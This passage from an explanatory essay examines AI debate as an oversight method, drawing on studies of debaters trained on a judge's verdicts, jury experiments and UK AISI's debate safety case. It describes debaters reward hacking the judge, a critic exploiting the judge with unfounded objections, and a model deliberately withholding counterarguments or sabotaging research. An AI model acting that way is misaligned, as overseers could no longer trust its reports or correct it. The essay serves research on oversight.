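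Ideally, a judge starts neutral and does not know which answer the model originally chose. Experimenters can hide that choice and assign a separate debater to each answer. A president, however, usually knows which department wrote the paper in front of him and which departments have been right before.

### Training on the verdict

An untrained debater may mislead a judge by accident, but one trained on the judge's verdicts has many chances to discover what the judge will accept. It can then engage in reward hacking, which means raising its reward without doing the task better. Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of its right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones, or 72 per cent of all its answers. If the model becomes more persuasive, so that the judge accepts 80 per cent of its wrong answers, the overall acceptance rate rises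 to about 87 per cent even if the model's accuracy falls to 65 per cent. Training on verdicts alone will favour this change.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes an attempt by Google DeepMind to prevent this in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI judge supplies the rewards. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both Alice, who solved competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The judge did not change during training, and the debaters never saw the answer key. In the baseline, Alice trained alone with the same judge.

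Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent with Bob and 72.6 per cent without him. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so Bob closed about 45 per cent of the gap. After the peak, the judge without Bob became steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and Alice's accuracy fell while her reward kept rising. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice kept her accuracy. This stability matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because a developer with no answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

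The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers pooled three baseline runs and four debate runs, and they acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain the difference is. They trained the debaters at a quarter of the learning rate and used only half of each batch for Alice's solutions. Slower learning might have delayed some of the hacking, though it does not obviously explain the higher peak.

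Without restrictions, models in both roles learned to win verdicts in ways that had little to do with the mathematics. Limiting Bob to between 50 and 150 words kept the contest balanced but also left less room to explain a subtle error.

Telling Bob to be honest did not solve the problem. In one version the researchers told him to confirm correct solutions, and in another to present the strongest evidence against Alice. After training he behaved the same way in both, rarely conceding, because he was rewarded only when Alice lost. Training rewards could also help the overseer. When the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers, she learned to ignore the instruction, and her accuracy reached a similar peak.

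Rebuttals also mattered more here than in experiments without training. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, the judge was more reliable if Alice could answer Bob's criticism. Alice's accuracy then nearly matched her accuracy with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. Adding a rebuttal did not help with the stronger judge.

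In another test, the researchers trained Bob with the answer key. He learned to classify Alice's solutions quite well when they rewarded him for his own verdict, but made slow progress when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the right one. The judge may have been too inconsistent for him to learn from, or too unlikely to change its initial view. Elasky and colleagues had found that a critic helps only if it classifies solutions better than the judge does. This result suggests that even a better critic may not improve the judge's verdict.

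Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with less reassuring results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that the solutions in that experiment became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with unfounded objections. Part of the difference may be because the solving model had almost mastered the easier problem set at the start, and because Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason.

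Solutions can improve while verdicts get worse. If a hostile critic persuades the judge to accept only 30 per cent of right solutions and 5 per cent of wrong ones, a right solution is still six times as likely to be accepted, so the solver still has a strong incentive to improve. But the judge rejects 70 per cent of right solutions. A developer who wants only the trained solver might tolerate that, but an overseer who has to act on the verdict, as Kennedy did, could not.

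Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs to be trained. The DeepMind team found that a fixed critic did no better than no critic. Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by selecting the best of many attempts. They found that a critic improved accuracy, but that optimising the critic as well added little. All of these results come from tasks with checkable answers, and persuasive nonsense may be harder to detect in questions of policy or value.

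### Mistakes that both sides share

Two copies of one model learned from the same text in the same way. If the text left out a fact, both copies lack it, and if the text contained a common error, both may have learned it. Assigning them opposite answers doesn't give either copy new information. Even when a copy could work out a missing fact, it may overlook it for the same reason its opponent does.

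Suppose each debater has a 20 per cent chance of missing a decisive fact. If they miss things independently, both will miss it 4 per cent of the time. If their omissions have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss it 12 per cent of the time. If they always miss the same things, both will miss it 20 per cent of the time, as often as one debater alone would.

There is little direct evidence on how strongly debaters' errors are correlated. In the mathematics debate, the critic may have accepted its opponent's untested claim because the two shared a blind spot, or because the critic was careless. To tell these apart, researchers would have to give the same flawed solutions to critics from the same model family and from others, and compare which errors each misses. Human advisers can share errors too, as Kennedy's did when both teams relied on the same low estimate of Soviet troops in Cuba.

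The judge may also make the same error as the debaters. In the DeepMind experiment, the judge and debaters were all Gemini models, and the researchers note that they had similar designs and training data. An overseer could choose debaters from different developers, but one would then probably argue better than the other, as happens with unequal lawyers in court.

### Juries

Several judges can correct one another's errors if those errors are independent. If each of seven judges is right 60 per cent of the time, their majority will be right about 71 per cent of the time. But if a common bias makes each of them right only 40 per cent of the time on some subject, the majority will be right about 29 per cent of the time. A debater who can steer the argument towards that subject is therefore more likely to mislead seven judges than one.

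Voudouris and colleagues (2026) analysed this danger in debates that narrow a question to smaller and smaller claims. According to Carro and colleagues, they showed that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that diverse juries might reduce the risk. They also predicted that juries whose members share a bias would keep that bias.

Carro and colleagues tested juries in the experiments where Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of scientific and technical questions. They formed the human juries by combining individual people's answers into group votes. When they gave confident members more weight, the juries were right 45.8 per cent of the time before the debate and 65.3 per cent after it. With a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent.

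Most of that improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. The individuals whose answers made up these votes were right about 61 per cent of the time after the debate, so weighted voting added about four points. Judging by the percentages, there were only 72 groups, too few to be sure of a gain that small. The gain is plausible, though, because a majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 67 per cent of the time. Discussion did not help people, who were right 63.0 per cent of the time before talking the question over with one another and 62.2 per cent after.

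No group method significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges over the whole procedure, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Among panels that began with a majority instructed to hold the correct general belief, accuracy fell from 92.6 to 81.9 per cent.

The researchers also counted how often judges in the minority changed their answers during discussions that did not require agreement:

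| Panel | Minority judges with the correct belief who switched | Minority judges with the incorrect belief who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from varied models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from varied models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, correct minorities gave way more often than incorrect ones, even though in the three-judge panels they had started out more confident. In the varied panels, incorrect minorities gave way more often, but this difference is statistically clear only for panels of seven. Accuracy in those varied panels was 61.3 per cent before the debate, had fallen to 58.3 per cent by the start of discussion, and rose to 64.3 per cent after it, a net gain of only three points.

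The judges in the varied panels were also told to play people of different backgrounds, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the models from that of the roles. All the judges were told what to believe, and such beliefs may not behave like real ones. An overseer using several AI judges would still do well to collect their verdicts before letting them confer.

### What a safety case for debate would have to assume

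A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sketched one for a model trained through debate. An AI company would use the model for its own research in a data centre with no outside connection. The model might work for 12 hours and send back a paper, and the company would then reset the data centre.

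The case rests on four claims. Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies. With those strategies, the model gives wrong answers in no more than a small share of cases. Further training during use keeps that share from growing. Finally, so few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm. These claims depend on assumptions that the failures above could break:

| Assumption | What would break it |
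|---|---|
| The debaters have tried the strategies that would pay best | Both copies leave out the same counterargument |
| Nobody can win with an obfuscated argument | The honest side has to find a flaw that it cannot locate |
| Small errors in subclaims do not change the answer | The argument is a long chain in which every step must be right |
| Human judgements have little systematic error | Confirmation bias, a debater trained to exploit the judge, or a jury with a common bias |
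| Continued training keeps errors rare | The judge becomes less reliable as training goes on |
| A few errors cannot do serious harm | The errors occur together |

The first assumption is hard to check because a model might deliberately avoid a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. It might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. From outside, this would look the same as both copies failing to find the counterargument. UK AISI suggests training Bob further while Alice stays fixed. If her reward hardly falls, she was probably not relying on Bob withholding counterarguments. The institute calls the lack of a robust method for checking this a major gap.

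An unstable argument is less dangerous, at least in prover-estimator debate, because Alice fails to establish her answer. Systematic human error is more serious because debaters learn something false from it, whereas judges' random mistakes should average out over training. UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case, and suggests letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased.

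The last claim could fail if errors are correlated, even if the average error rate is as low as promised. Suppose the model takes 1,000 actions, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of being bad, and five bad actions are enough to sabotage the research. If the errors are independent, the chance of five or more is about 0.4 per cent. If they always come in groups of five at the same average rate, the chance is about 18 per cent. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop errors from building up across sessions, but UK AISI acknowledges that copies of one system might act alike without communicating.

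UK AISI does not think current techniques can support a strong version of this argument. The sketch also excludes decisions in which a single error could do great harm, such as Kennedy's choice between a blockade and an air strike, because retraining afterwards would come too late.
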